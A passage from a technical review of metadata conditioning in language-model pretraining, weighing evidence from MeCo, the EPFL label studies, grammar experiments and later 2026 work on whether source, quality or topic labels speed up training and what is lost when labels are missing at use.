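| 1.6 billion | C4, 160B tokens | 50.5 | 51.6 | 1.1 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb, 160B tokens | 53.2 | 54.0 | 0.8 |

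Each row compares two single runs, so no row is strong evidence alone, but together they are more convincing. If labels made no difference, the chance of six gains in six comparisons would be 1 in 64. The average gain is 0.7 points, and random variation of 0.35 points per comparison would move an average of six by only about 0.14. Even with twice as much variation, 0.7 would be hard to explain by chance. The labels therefore probably helped in this setup, though a later attempt to reproduce the speedup failed.

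The table gives little evidence about how the gain changes with model size. Gao and colleagues see larger gains in the models with at least a billion parameters, but they describe the trend as noisy. The largest model was also trained on half as much data, and at a lower learning rate because training was unstable at the usual one. It scored lower than the model with 3 billion parameters.

Scores on OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy improved in all six comparisons, with gains of 0.8 to 5.2 points on OpenBookQA. TruthfulQA scores improved only in the three comparisons with 1.6 billion parameters and fell at every other size. Leaving out TruthfulQA reduces the average gain only slightly, from 0.7 to 0.6 points. HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande scores each improved in only two of the six comparisons. The labels may therefore help models learn or recall facts without making them better at everything.

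### Higher scores without better prediction

The labelled model's slightly worse perplexity can be turned into a compute ratio. The published perplexities correspond to a loss of 2.588 for the labelled model, and of 2.580 and 2.557 for the standard model after 160 and 240 billion tokens. If the loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, a standard model would have matched the labelled model's loss after

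160 · 1.5^(−0.0075/0.0230) ≈ 140

billion tokens. That is a compute ratio of about 0.88, although the rounding of the published perplexities allows anything from about 0.7 to 1. Judged by its benchmark average, the same model looks as if it had trained 1.5 times as fast.

Loss usually predicts benchmark performance better than it does here. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained using several methods to stretch a limited supply of text, all fell on a single curve relating validation loss to benchmark performance. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), benchmark accuracy varied much more than validation loss but supported the same main conclusions. Labels could still be an exception, but both results are a reason to look for an explanation before accepting that they are.

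Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested metadata conditioning on artificial data. They generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars, built by choosing one of two sets of rules at each of five levels. The metadata labels revealed one, three or all five of these choices, and half of the training strings had blank labels. When the researchers withheld the labels at test time, every model had almost the same loss as one trained without labels.

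The models still differed greatly in how often they completed a string correctly from a short prompt. Given the first 25 symbols, the model trained without labels wrote a grammatical string 82% of the time, and the model trained with three-level labels 88%. Given only the first five, the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, and the model trained with labels 7%.

To explain this, Higuchi and colleagues split prediction into two parts:

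p(continuation | prompt) = Σ p(label | prompt) · p(continuation | prompt, label)

where the sum is over all possible labels. Training with labels makes it easier to learn how each kind of text continues. But it gives the model less practice in working out which kind of text it is reading, because the label usually reveals this. A long prompt makes the kind of text obvious, so the model keeps the benefit without the drawback. Higuchi and colleagues argue that the two effects cancel out in the average loss.

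This explanation fits MeCo's results fairly well, since prompts with five solved examples are long. But if the effects simply cancelled, the labelled models should have had a higher loss near the start of a string and a lower one later. Higuchi and colleagues checked the loss at several positions and found almost no difference at any of them.

Part of the answer may be that a string is correct only if every symbol is right, so small error rates compound. If one model gets 0.1% of symbols wrong and another gets 0.2% wrong, the first would produce a correct 200-symbol string 82% of the time and the second 67%, although their losses would differ by only about 0.001. This can't explain MeCo's gains, however, because its benchmarks mostly involve choosing between short answers.

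Another possibility is that a model can improve on a small set of facts without much effect on its average loss, because most web text doesn't depend on those facts. Measuring the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions would test more directly whether labels make those answers more likely. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* uses this measure for tests that are too hard for small models.

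For now, loss alone is not a reliable measure of how labels affect a model's capabilities. It can fail to show a gain, as with MeCo, or a weakness, such as the failure on short prompts. Studies that report only a compute ratio also need benchmark scores, and those that rely on benchmark scores alone need enough runs to rule out noise.

The loss can also overstate the benefit of labels, because a label contains information that makes the text easier to predict. In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) labelled documents by source, type of content and how long the information would stay valid, and reported that the training loss fell faster than in standard training. Some of that advantage must come from the information in the labels, and it would disappear on unlabelled text.

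### Random strings work as well as addresses

To find out what the label contributes, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", using the same string for every document from that domain. The model's average score was again 56.7%, which suggests that grouping documents by domain matters more than the meaning of the domain name. They also tried labels with more or less detail.

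| Label | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| Domain name (MeCo) | 56.7 |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| Short topic written by another model | 56.6 |
| Domain name for the most common 0.2% of domains, otherwise "unknown" | 56.4 |
| Domain name for the most common 2% of domains, otherwise "unknown" | 56.3 |
| Last part of the domain name only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
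| None | 55.7 |

Generating the topics took about as much computing time as training the model, so Gao and colleagues included them only for analysis.

They conclude from the lower rows that domain names provide the right level of detail and that labels on rare domains help too. The evidence is weak. The seven labelled scores have a standard deviation of 0.23 points, about what repeating the same experiment seven times would produce. Naming the most common 2% of domains also did slightly worse than naming only the most common 0.2%, although it gave 65% of the documents a real label instead of 42%.

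All seven labelled models beat the standard one, which is more informative. All seven also did better on OpenBookQA, while four did worse on ARC-Easy, so only the OpenBookQA gain looks dependable. But every comparison in the table uses the same standard run, so if that run scored low by chance, all the labels look better than they should.

The test with random strings shows only that the model doesn't need to recognise the words in the address. It may still use what a label stands for, because after training on thousands of documents under one string, it could learn that the string marks an encyclopedia or a forum.

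The experiment also lacks a control that gives every document the same meaningless label, so the gain could partly come from having a few extra tokens before the text. Higuchi and colleagues guarded against this by putting blank tokens before their unlabelled strings, because earlier work had suggested that even neutral tokens can affect training. The small difference between "org" and a full address makes this explanation worth testing, but *Beyond URLs* found that coarse labels made no noticeable difference, which counts against it.

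Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses for how grouping might help. The model may learn which sources are useful and give them more weight, in effect improving its own mixture of training data. They cite an experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which a special token before invented biographies helped a model memorise them from a mixture that included unrelated text. The labels may instead help the model organise what it learns, without learning which groups are better.

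The first hypothesis would explain why the gains seem to favour factual questions. If it is right, labels should also help most when text quality varies widely. The results on different collections don't clearly show this. The gain was 0.8 points on RefinedWeb and 1.0 on DCLM, from which a filter had removed much of the weaker text. With one run per model, noise could hide a real difference. Gao and colleagues call both hypotheses preliminary.

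### Choosing an address at the time of use

Even after the cooldown, the labelled model scores slightly higher when the prompt includes a suitable web address. Gao and colleagues made up one address for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, without trying several and keeping the best. Adding these addresses raised the labelled model's average from 56.7% to 57.2% and the standard model's from 55.7% to 55.8%. Li and colleagues tested the released MeCo model on a partly different set of ten benchmarks, and suitable addresses raised its average from 52.4% to 53.0%.

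The effect can be larger when the prompt contains no solved examples. On CommonsenseQA, the labelled model scored 54.7% without a web address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address also made the model's writing less toxic.

Random strings seem to work just as well for training, but they would give developers less of this control. A developer couldn't make up a new string and expect the model to associate it with a particular kind of site.

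### Source labels in a production model

StepFun has since used labels of this kind to train a much larger model, a mixture of experts with 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are used for each token (*Step 3.5 Flash*, 2026). It put a readable label before each training example, giving the type of content (such as code, book, paper or web page), the language, the domain and the source.

For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict both the label and the text:

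loss = −Σ log p(label tokens) − Σ log p(text tokens | label)

After that, StepFun dropped the first term, so the label stayed in front of the text but the model no longer had to predict it. StepFun reasoned that the model had probably learned to use the labels by then, so all further training could go into predicting the text. MeCo leaves the label out of the loss from the beginning. StepFun's description of the labels doesn't mention an unlabelled cooldown either, though later training on conversations might serve the same purpose.

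*Step 3.5 Flash* reports that the developer StepFun adopted source labels, but it gives no scores for training with and without them. Its controlled experiments on the model's design compare versions of attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. StepFun justified using the labels by citing MeCo, *Beyond URLs* and the work of Allen-Zhu and Li, so its decision is not independent evidence of a speedup. The model was pretrained on about 17.6 trillion tokens, 110 times as many as in MeCo's main experiment, and a saving measured on the smaller run may not hold at that scale.

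## Does the speedup replicate, and which labels produce it?

A group at EPFL in Switzerland tested labels on a different text collection in two studies. The results support the general idea behind MeCo more than its specific recipe. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) found that full web addresses let a model match standard pretraining with 40% fewer tokens, but it found no benefit from MeCo's own recipe or from quality and topic labels. Six months later, *Beyond URLs* found that quality and topic labels did help when they were more detailed.

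### Full web addresses against simpler labels

All the models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that an automatic filter rated as educational. Two new tokens marked the beginning and end of each label, and the loss covered only the text. Fan and colleagues left the label empty for 10% of the data throughout the run, instead of using a cooldown, so that every checkpoint would work without labels. They also left it empty in the main benchmark tests, so a label in the prompt could not raise the scores.

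The researchers compared three kinds of label: the page's full web address; a quality score, which rated how educational the page was as a whole number; and a topic and format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article", each chosen from a fixed list of 24. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks, with five solved examples in each prompt.

| Label before the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (standard pretraining) | 46.7 |
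| Empty label | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.7 |
| Address and quality score | 46.1 |
| Address, topic and format | 46.7 |
| Address, quality score, topic and format | 46.0 |
| MeCo | 46.7 |

The model trained with full addresses reached the standard model's final average after 60 billion tokens, a speedup of about 1.7 times. It did better on all nine benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.1 points, and the largest gain (on ARC-Easy) made up less than a third of the total. The gains were more even than in MeCo's main experiment, but they appeared only when the prompt included solved examples.

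Each score comes from a single run, but the table gives a rough idea of the noise. Apart from the full-address model, the scores lie between 46.0 and 46.7, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The full-address model's gain of 1.1 points is well outside that variation. *Beyond URLs* later reported an average of 47.7 over three seeds for the same setup, so the gain from addresses is probably real.

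It is therefore odd that adding a second label removed the benefit. Fan and colleagues suggest that the labels give conflicting signals, because the groups a model forms from addresses may not match the fixed categories. But a model could learn to ignore a token that doesn't help. The benefit also disappeared in the second study, when the group combined addresses with a more detailed quality score. That model learned faster at first but finished about level with standard pretraining. In four attempts, no model with both an address and another label in front of the text kept the address's benefit. Either the second label interferes for unexplained reasons, or the benefit depends on unidentified details of the setup.

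### Why MeCo's gain did not reappear

Fan and colleagues offer three possible reasons for their failure to reproduce MeCo's result: different data, different models and a different test suite.

The models are the least likely cause of the different results. Both groups used Llama-style models with about 1.5 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues saw gains at four model sizes. The data could matter more, because FineWeb-Edu contains only pages rated as educational, so knowing the website may add little information about a page's quality. But full addresses worked on the same data, so the data can fully explain the difference only if it favours one kind of address label over another.

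The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement between the original MeCo results and EPFL's. Eight of the ten benchmarks in MeCo's published average are also in the EPFL suite. The other two, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, account for most of MeCo's gain. On the eight shared benchmarks, MeCo beat standard pretraining by 0.2 points in the original experiment and trailed it by 0.1 points at EPFL. Differences this small are well within the noise, so both groups found almost no effect on these tests.

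The remaining question is why full addresses did so much better, gaining 1.3 points on the same eight benchmarks. MeCo differs from the successful EPFL run in two ways. It saves the unlabelled text for the end, and its labels contain only the domain name.

The timing of the unlabelled text probably isn't responsible. When Gao and colleagues mixed 10% unlabelled text throughout training, their model averaged 56.4%, compared with 56.7% with the cooldown.

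The length of the address is a more plausible explanation. In *Beyond URLs*, the domain alone gave an average of 47.2, the part after the domain gave 46.9, and the opening "https://" gave 46.6, against 47.7 for the whole address. If the EPFL version of MeCo used only domain names, as the original did, the expected gain would have been at most about half a point, and one unlucky run could have hidden it. But Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between full addresses and domain names, which also weakens this explanation.

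The failed reproduction is therefore only weak evidence that MeCo doesn't work. But it leaves the figure of 33% less data supported by one group's experiments, and the independent evidence is for a different label.

### Detailed labels did better than coarse ones

The second study used the same model design, data and benchmarks as the first, but with more precise labels. The coarse label was the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decimal score for a page, rounded to 3, 4 or 5 because the dataset leaves out pages with lower ratings. The fine label was the same score in tenths, written as a number from 25 to 50. For topics, the fine label was a free-form description written by a language model, such as "quantum physics, research paper".

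| Label before the text | Possible values | Average score | Tokens needed to match standard pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 | 100 billion |
| Quality score, rounded | 3 | 46.6 | no saving |
| Quality score, in tenths | 26 | 47.3 | 60 billion |
| Topic and format, fixed lists | 576 | 46.7 | no saving |
| Topic and format, free wording | unlimited | 47.3 | 80 billion |
| Full web address | up to one per page | 47.7 | 60 billion |

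The two fine-grained labels ended with the same average score, yet one appears to save twice as many tokens as the other. These savings depend on where two noisy curves cross, so the final scores are more reliable.

*Beyond URLs* concludes that fine detail makes a label useful. The results fit this within each kind of label but not across kinds, since a quality score with 26 values helped and a topic label with 576 values did not. Adding a quality score to a URL also removed the gain, even though it made the label more detailed. Detail may matter, but it can't be the only factor.

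The statistical support is also modest. The scores for the fine labels are averages over three seeds, while the score for standard pretraining comes from one run. By the noise estimate above, a gain of 0.6 points is roughly twice the uncertainty in such a comparison. The group repeated only the setups that had beaten standard pretraining, so a coarse label that scored poorly by chance in its first run would not have been rerun. Both fine labels beat their coarse versions by a similar amount, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

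To see why detail might help, the researchers used probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a document from a model's internal activity. Probes identified a document's topic most accurately in models trained with fine labels, less accurately in models trained with coarse labels, and least accurately in the standard model. Coarse labels thus improved the representation of topics without improving benchmark scores, so better representations alone don't explain the speedup.

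### Tokens that carry no information

The EPFL studies used several controls, absent from MeCo's experiments, to test whether any extra tokens in front of the text would help. An empty label gave no gain, and neither did "https://", which is nearly the same for every page.

A third control gave a different result. The group added five new tokens to the vocabulary and put the same five in front of 90% of the training sequences. The model could learn its own use for them. Its average score was 47.1, 0.4 points above standard pretraining.

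The five tokens are the same for every document, so they can't carry information about any particular one, but the model can vary how much attention it pays to each token. In the last layer, this attention pattern differed between high-quality and low-quality documents but did not clearly separate topics or formats. *Beyond URLs* takes this as a sign that the model used the tokens to sort documents by quality without being given any labels. The attention analysis doesn't show that this sorting raised the scores, and the gain of 0.4 is close to the noise. If the gain is real, it accounts for a substantial part of the gain from informative labels.

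### Labels placed after the text

A label can also follow the document, so that the model has to predict it from what it has just read. Training then minimises

loss = −Σ log p(text tokens) − Σ log p(label tokens | text)

where the second sum is an extra task. To predict that a page is a forum thread about video games, the model needs an internal summary of the page, and learning to produce such summaries might help with other tasks.

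Free-form topics worked best in this position, averaging 47.3, followed by the rounded quality score at 47.1. The models trained with these two labels matched standard pretraining after about 80 billion tokens. Addresses and detailed quality scores reached 46.8, and topics from fixed lists reached 46.7.

The ranking for quality scores is the reverse of the ranking when the label came first. The researchers suspect that predicting a two-digit score took up too much of the model's capacity. In their probes, the model trained with detailed scores was slightly better at recognising quality and worse at recognising topics.

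However, the whole difference comes from one benchmark. The model with detailed scores got 36.5% on Social IQA, while every other model in the comparison got between 40% and 42%. Without that benchmark, the two models average 48.0 each. It would be worth finding out what went wrong on Social IQA before accepting an explanation based on what the models learned.

Combining positions didn't help either, since a model with the address in front and the rounded quality score at the end did no better than one with the address alone.

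### Why a lower training loss can mislead

In the first study, full addresses were also the only label that made the training loss fall faster. Fan and colleagues took this as evidence that addresses speed up learning. The second study gives a different explanation, which it calls a copying effect. The address en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata reveals that the word "metadata" is about to appear, so a model that can copy from the address will predict the page better without having learned anything more about the world.

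A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an address reveals three words to which the model would otherwise have assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000 each. This reduces the total loss on the page by 3 · ln 1,000, or about 21. On a page of 1,000 tokens, the average loss falls by 0.02. In the learning-curve example above, an improvement of that size required 12% more compute.

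In general, a label lowers the best achievable loss by exactly the information it adds about the text:

H(text | context) − H(text | context, label) = I(text; label | context)

Here H is the uncertainty that remains after the model has seen what follows the bar, and I is the mutual information, the part of that uncertainty that the label removes. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to make a model rely on its labels so that the labels can control it. In measurements of efficiency, the mutual information is a bias that has to be removed.

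The formula also explains why coarse labels barely affect the loss curve. A label with three possible values carries at most ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, of information, which is about 0.001 nats per token over 1,000 tokens.

The experiment with parts of the address supports the copying explanation. The part after the domain, which often contains the page's title, reduced the training loss almost as fast as the full address, but it raised the benchmark average by only 0.2 points. None of the other setups that beat standard pretraining on benchmarks showed a clearly faster fall in loss. MeCo also did not improve the loss on unlabelled text, which is a fairer test.

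Labels may make training more stable, a benefit that copying would not explain. The standard run had larger sudden jumps in loss than the successful labelled runs, but there was only one standard run, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Tests from 2026

No study from 2026 repeats the EPFL comparison exactly, but three are relevant to it. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on English-language news, labelling each article with its web address, country and continent. In models with a billion parameters, the address alone lowered perplexity almost as much as all three labels together, while the country or continent alone lowered it less. The labelled models also reached any given perplexity with fewer training tokens.

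This result also appears to favor detailed labels, but copying could explain some of it. During the perplexity tests, the models were given the label immediately before the headline, and the addresses of news articles often contain words from the headline. One of the paper's analyses suggests that providing the label at test time contributed more than training with it. Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute the advantage of addresses to country codes and the identity of the news outlet. Testing a version with only the domain name would help separate these explanations. The experiments used one random seed per setup.

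Cui and colleagues at NVIDIA provide the strongest evidence against the rule that coarse labels don't help. They labelled the mathematics and code in their training data, about 15% of the total, using only five quality levels, from "low" to "high". A model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch with these labels, averaged 48.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1% for standard pretraining. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 50.2%, compared with 35.8%.

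Those scores come from prompts that included a quality label. In experiments that continued training an existing model, Cui and colleagues also tested prompts without the label, and the results were close to those of standard training. Their coarse labels thus let a user request the model's best work, whereas the EPFL benchmarks in the tables above measure performance without such a request. Prompt labels also helped the EPFL models slightly. Adding "Quality Score: 5" raised the average score of the model with coarse quality labels from 46.6 to 47.0, and adding suitable topic labels raised the topic model's average from 46.7 to 47.5.

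The size of NVIDIA's gain also depends on how the standard model is prompted. Cui and colleagues tried the quality labels in the standard model's prompts too. In one continued-training experiment, the standard model averaged 46.8% with a prompt chosen from these labels and 49.6% with one chosen from written descriptions of high-quality text. The model trained with quality labels averaged 53.1%, a lead of 6.3 or 3.5 points. Even the smaller lead is much larger than any effect in the EPFL studies. Mathematics and code may suit quality labels better than general web pages do, because a worked solution can be plainly right or wrong.

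Castillo and colleagues used much more detailed labels. They described each short segment of text with a selection from 844 automatically detected features, and fed these to the model through a separate channel. Their model of about 3 billion parameters scored 35.0% on MMLU's exam questions, while Pythia, an older model of similar size, scored 38.6% after similar fine-tuning. They attribute the lower score to repeated data, because their model went through the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. The two models also trained on different text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels, but it does show that very detailed labels don't guarantee a more capable model.

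### What this suggests for good and bad tokens

Neither EPFL study tested labels for norms, such as the good and bad tokens that Korbak and colleagues used, so any conclusion about them is an inference. A two-valued label is even coarser than the rounded quality score, which left the benchmark average unchanged, so the natural guess is that labeling text as good or bad neither speeds up pretraining nor slows it down by much. Korbak and colleagues found small and mixed differences on English benchmarks, which is consistent with this guess.

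This guess is uncertain for two reasons. First, the EPFL labels described whole documents, while Korbak and colleagues marked every sentence, so a page of 1,000 tokens might carry 40 marks. Second, FineWeb-Edu already excluded the worst pages, so the quality labels could only separate good pages from better ones. On unfiltered text, a mark that separates abuse from ordinary conversation would give a model more information.

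"Neutral" is also a loose description of what the experiments found, because a comparison between two single runs can easily miss an effect of half a point in either direction. In these studies, a gain of 0.6 points was equivalent to saving 20 to 40 billion tokens out of 100 billion. A good or bad mark could therefore waste a tenth of the training tokens without a test of this size detecting it.

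## What is lost when the label is missing at the time of use?

Most people who use a language model don't put a web address or quality score above their question. A model trained on labelled text may rely on the labels, and a prompt without one differs from most of its training data.

### Labels from start to finish

Gao and colleagues trained a model with a web address above every document and no cooldown. On prompts without addresses, it averaged 50.3%, 5.4 points below standard pretraining. The standard model had passed 50.3% after 32 billion tokens, a fifth of the way through its run. The 5.4-point loss is the largest benchmark loss in the controlled studies of metadata conditioning, and training on a small amount of unlabelled text prevents it.

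| Training data | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | Average of the other eight tests | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels (standard) | 42.7 | 64.8 | 56.2 | 55.7 |
| Labels throughout | 28.8 | 37.2 | 54.6 | 50.3 |
| Labels on 90%, with unlabelled text mixed in | 43.1 | 63.7 | 57.2 | 56.4 |
| Labels, then a 10% cooldown (MeCo) | 44.1 | 63.8 | 57.4 | 56.7 |
| Labels, then a 20% cooldown | 46.0 | 64.2 | 57.2 | 56.8 |
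| Labels, then a 30% cooldown | 45.0 | 60.9 | 57.0 | 56.2 |

Two tests account for more than three quarters of the loss. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, the model did little better than guessing. But it lost only 2.7 points on ARC-Easy, which covers the same school subjects, so it had probably learned the science.

The scoring method may partly explain why scores on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA fell so much further than the rest. The test suite calibrates each benchmark separately, and one common calibration divides an answer's probability by the probability the model gives it without the question. The model computes that second probability from an almost empty prompt, where a model that has never seen unlabelled text is likely to be least reliable. This explanation applies only if the two benchmarks use that calibration.

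The speed of the recovery also suggests that the labelled model already had the knowledge before its cooldown. If it averaged about 50% at that point, the last 16 billion tokens raised its average by more than six points, compared with 0.7 points for the standard model. The model can't have learned that much new material from 16 billion tokens, so the cooldown must mostly have made existing knowledge available without a label. Testing the fully labelled model with addresses in its prompts would be a more direct check.

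Gao and colleagues prefer a cooldown to mixing because its gains were larger and more consistent. The averages differ by only 0.3 points, which could be noise, and so could most of the differences between the three cooldown lengths.

### A controlled test of short prompts

Those benchmark prompts included five solved examples, and the examples could have hidden a weakness on shorter prompts. Higuchi and colleagues tested for that weakness in their experiment with artificial grammars, where they could control exactly what information a label gave.

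Each string starts as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, so the final string has between 32 and 243 symbols. A virtual coin toss in each round determines which of two sets of rules applies to the whole string. For example, one set might turn A into BC, while the other turns A into CCB.

The labels used in training revealed the first toss, the first three or all five. At test time, the researchers left the label blank, gave each model the beginning of a string and had it generate the rest.

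A parsing algorithm then checked whether the rules could have produced each resulting string. The check was lenient because it accepted strings that mixed the two sets of rules within a single round. The table shows the percentage of strings that passed.

| Tosses revealed in training | 1 symbol given | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
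| One | 20 | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| Three | 0 | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Five | 0 | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

On five-symbol prompts, the models trained with three-toss and five-toss labels almost always failed. On prompts of 25 or more symbols, the labelled models scored higher than the unlabelled one in five of six comparisons and one point lower in the other. Most of these differences are about as large as the reported spread in the results, so the evidence for a benefit on long prompts is much weaker than the evidence for harm on short ones.

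The unlabelled model also failed with only one symbol, so every model needed some context. The three-toss labels raised the amount needed from at most five symbols to at most ten, which is less than a third of the shortest string. The 20% in the first column is unreliable, since its standard deviation of 40 points is what four complete failures and one complete success would produce.

Labels that revealed only one toss did no clear harm at five symbols. Higuchi and colleagues therefore advise against labels that give more information than a model could infer from a typical prompt. This advice conflicts with the EPFL results on real text, where only detailed labels sped up training. A developer may have to accept more dependence on labels to get a larger speedup.

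### Less practice at identifying the text

To find out why short prompts caused trouble, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the coin tosses from the models' internal activity. They used 7,000 strings for training and 1,500 others for the final test, all without labels. A prediction counted as correct only if every toss up to a given round was right, so random guessing would get all five tosses right about 3% of the time.

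When the classifiers used activity from the first five symbols, their accuracy was close to chance for models trained with three-toss or five-toss labels. They did noticeably better on the model trained without labels. After 50 or 100 symbols, the gap had mostly disappeared.

This fits Higuchi and colleagues' theory that a model gets less practice at identifying a text when the label already does so, although one might expect labels to teach the model what to look for.

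Suppose, with numbers chosen to resemble the results, that once the grammar is identified, a model trained with labels continues a string correctly 90% of the time and a standard model 84% of the time. After a long prompt, both models identify the grammar 98% of the time, so the labelled model succeeds in 0.98 · 0.90, or 88%, of cases and the standard model in 82%. After a short prompt, the labelled model identifies the grammar only 8% of the time and the standard model 97%, so their success rates are 7% and 81%.

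The theory explains the general pattern but not the size of the collapse. Half of the labelled models' training strings had blank labels, so these models still had plenty of training without labels. Training a standard model for half as long would show whether halving the unlabelled training is enough to cause such a failure. If that model did well on short prompts, the labels must have interfered in some way other than by reducing the amount of unlabelled training.

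The losses are also hard to reconcile with the theory, since all four models were within 0.0001 of each other even at the sixth symbol. One possible explanation is that the linear classifiers could detect only information stored in a simple form. The models trained with labels may have stored it differently, or may not have needed all of it to predict the next symbol.

### Smaller losses on real text

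Fan and colleagues ran the closest test on real web pages when they repeated their benchmarks without solved examples, again with an empty label in the prompts. The last column shows how much each average changed when they added five examples to the prompt.

| Label in training | Average without examples | Change with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard pretraining) | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| Empty label | 46.7 | 0.0 |
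| Full web address | 46.9 | +0.9 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | +0.8 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | +0.4 |
| Address and quality score | 45.8 | +0.3 |
| Address, topic and format | 46.0 | +0.7 |
| Address, quality score, topic and format | 46.2 | −0.2 |
| MeCo | 46.2 | +0.5 |

Without examples, the gain from full addresses shrank to 0.2 points, and the model trained with quality scores fell 0.9 points behind standard pretraining. Six of the seven models trained with informative labels did worse than the standard model on short prompts, although the average shortfall across the seven was only half a point. Six of the seven benefited from examples, while the two models that had never seen such a label gained nothing from them on average. Fan and colleagues point out that this agrees with the grammar experiment.

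That shortfall comes entirely from CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande. On each, the labelled models trailed standard pretraining by an average of 2.5 points, while on the other seven tests they were level with it. The model without a cooldown also lost the most on CommonsenseQA, so that test may be unusually sensitive to missing labels. The WinoGrande result is more doubtful, because the standard model strangely scored two points higher on it without examples than with them. Excluding WinoGrande, the model trained with full addresses leads by 0.6 points, even on short prompts.

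Adding examples lengthens a prompt and also shows the model what form the answer should take. Another way to test the explanation is to supply the missing label and see whether it helps more when the prompt contains less information. It did for MeCo. Without examples, adding a trivia site's address raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 54.0% to 57.4%. With five examples in the prompt, suitable addresses raised the average on the same benchmarks only from 58.7% to 58.9%. The address alone provided most of the benefit of five solved examples. However, Gao and colleagues did not report matching scores for a standard model prompted without examples, so it isn't clear whether MeCo loses anything on short prompts or only gains from a label.

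Mukherjee and colleagues directly measured how a missing label affects perplexity. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same news articles, one with labels and one without, and tested each model with and without labels. Their training recipe did not include a cooldown or blank labels.

| Training | Perplexity with labels in the test | Perplexity without labels in the test |
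|---|---|---|
| With labels | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Without labels | 9.85 | 9.97 |

The model trained with labels was the best of the four when it had them and the worst when it didn't. Without labels, its loss was ln(10.45/9.97), or about 0.05, higher than that of the standard model. On the invented learning curve used earlier, that gap corresponds to about a quarter of the training run. The effect was milder for models trained on news from a single continent, where a model trained with labels but used without them still fell between the fully labelled and fully unlabelled cases. This may be because articles from the same continent are more alike, so the labels provide less information about each one.

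In *Beyond URLs*, probes identified a document's topic, quality and author more easily when the model had been trained with labels. The authorship test used 2,157 newspaper articles by 13 writers. This result does not necessarily contradict the grammar experiment, because the probes measured activity at the 100th token of each document, by which point the disadvantage in the grammar experiment had mostly disappeared too. Repeating the measurement at the fifth or tenth token would show whether training with real labels also makes these properties harder to identify early in a document.

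### Does this matter for chat assistants?

The near-total failure on artificial strings probably won't occur in ordinary use. A model can infer little about the grammar from the first few symbols of such a string, but it can identify the language of even a short question, and usually the subject. An assistant also tends to receive its developer's instructions before the user's question, so the full prompt is often hundreds of tokens long.

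A longer prompt helps only if the added text is evidence about the missing label. In the grammar experiment, every extra symbol was evidence about the hidden tosses. Standard instructions to be polite and helpful indicate that the model is in a conversation, but not whether the answer should draw on textbooks or forum posts. Any remaining weakness would be easiest to find with short questions that leave the type of source open.

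Training on conversations may act as a cooldown and remove much of the model's dependence on labels, but Gao and colleagues did not study this later training. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that StepFun's model, which was pretrained with labels, scored 97.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, after further training. These results suggest that pretraining with labels is compatible with a strong assistant. They can rule out only a severe loss, because a version pretrained without labels might have scored higher or lower.

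A developer can also keep the labels during later training. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned their models to follow instructions, using made-up web addresses in the same format as the pretraining labels. They then asked the models questions about local facts. The questions named the country, so the label added little information. The labelled models, tested with labels, beat the unlabelled ones by 0.9 points at one billion parameters and by 1.4 points at three billion.

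### Ways to avoid the dependence

Adding a cooldown or a share of unlabelled text takes almost no extra compute, since either one replaces labelled text instead of lengthening the training run. Both reliably restore average performance on long prompts. The evidence for short prompts is less reassuring, because the grammar models failed even with half of their data unlabelled, and the EPFL models still showed a small shortfall with a tenth unlabelled. Higuchi and colleagues did not try a cooldown, which would be useful to add to their experiment and would take little compute.

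The developer can instead add a default label to every prompt, which the user need not see. This may even improve on unlabelled performance, as the trivia site's address did for MeCo. But the label has to suit the task, and even a suitable one can lower scores. When Gao and colleagues used the address of the forum 4chan, the model's score on ARC-Easy fell by 2.9 points. An address invented for science quizzes lowered the ARC-Easy score by 1.5 points when the prompt included five examples.

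Putting the label after the text avoids this mismatch between training and use, because the model never sees a label before predicting the document. In the EPFL experiments, though, web addresses lost most of their benefit when placed there.

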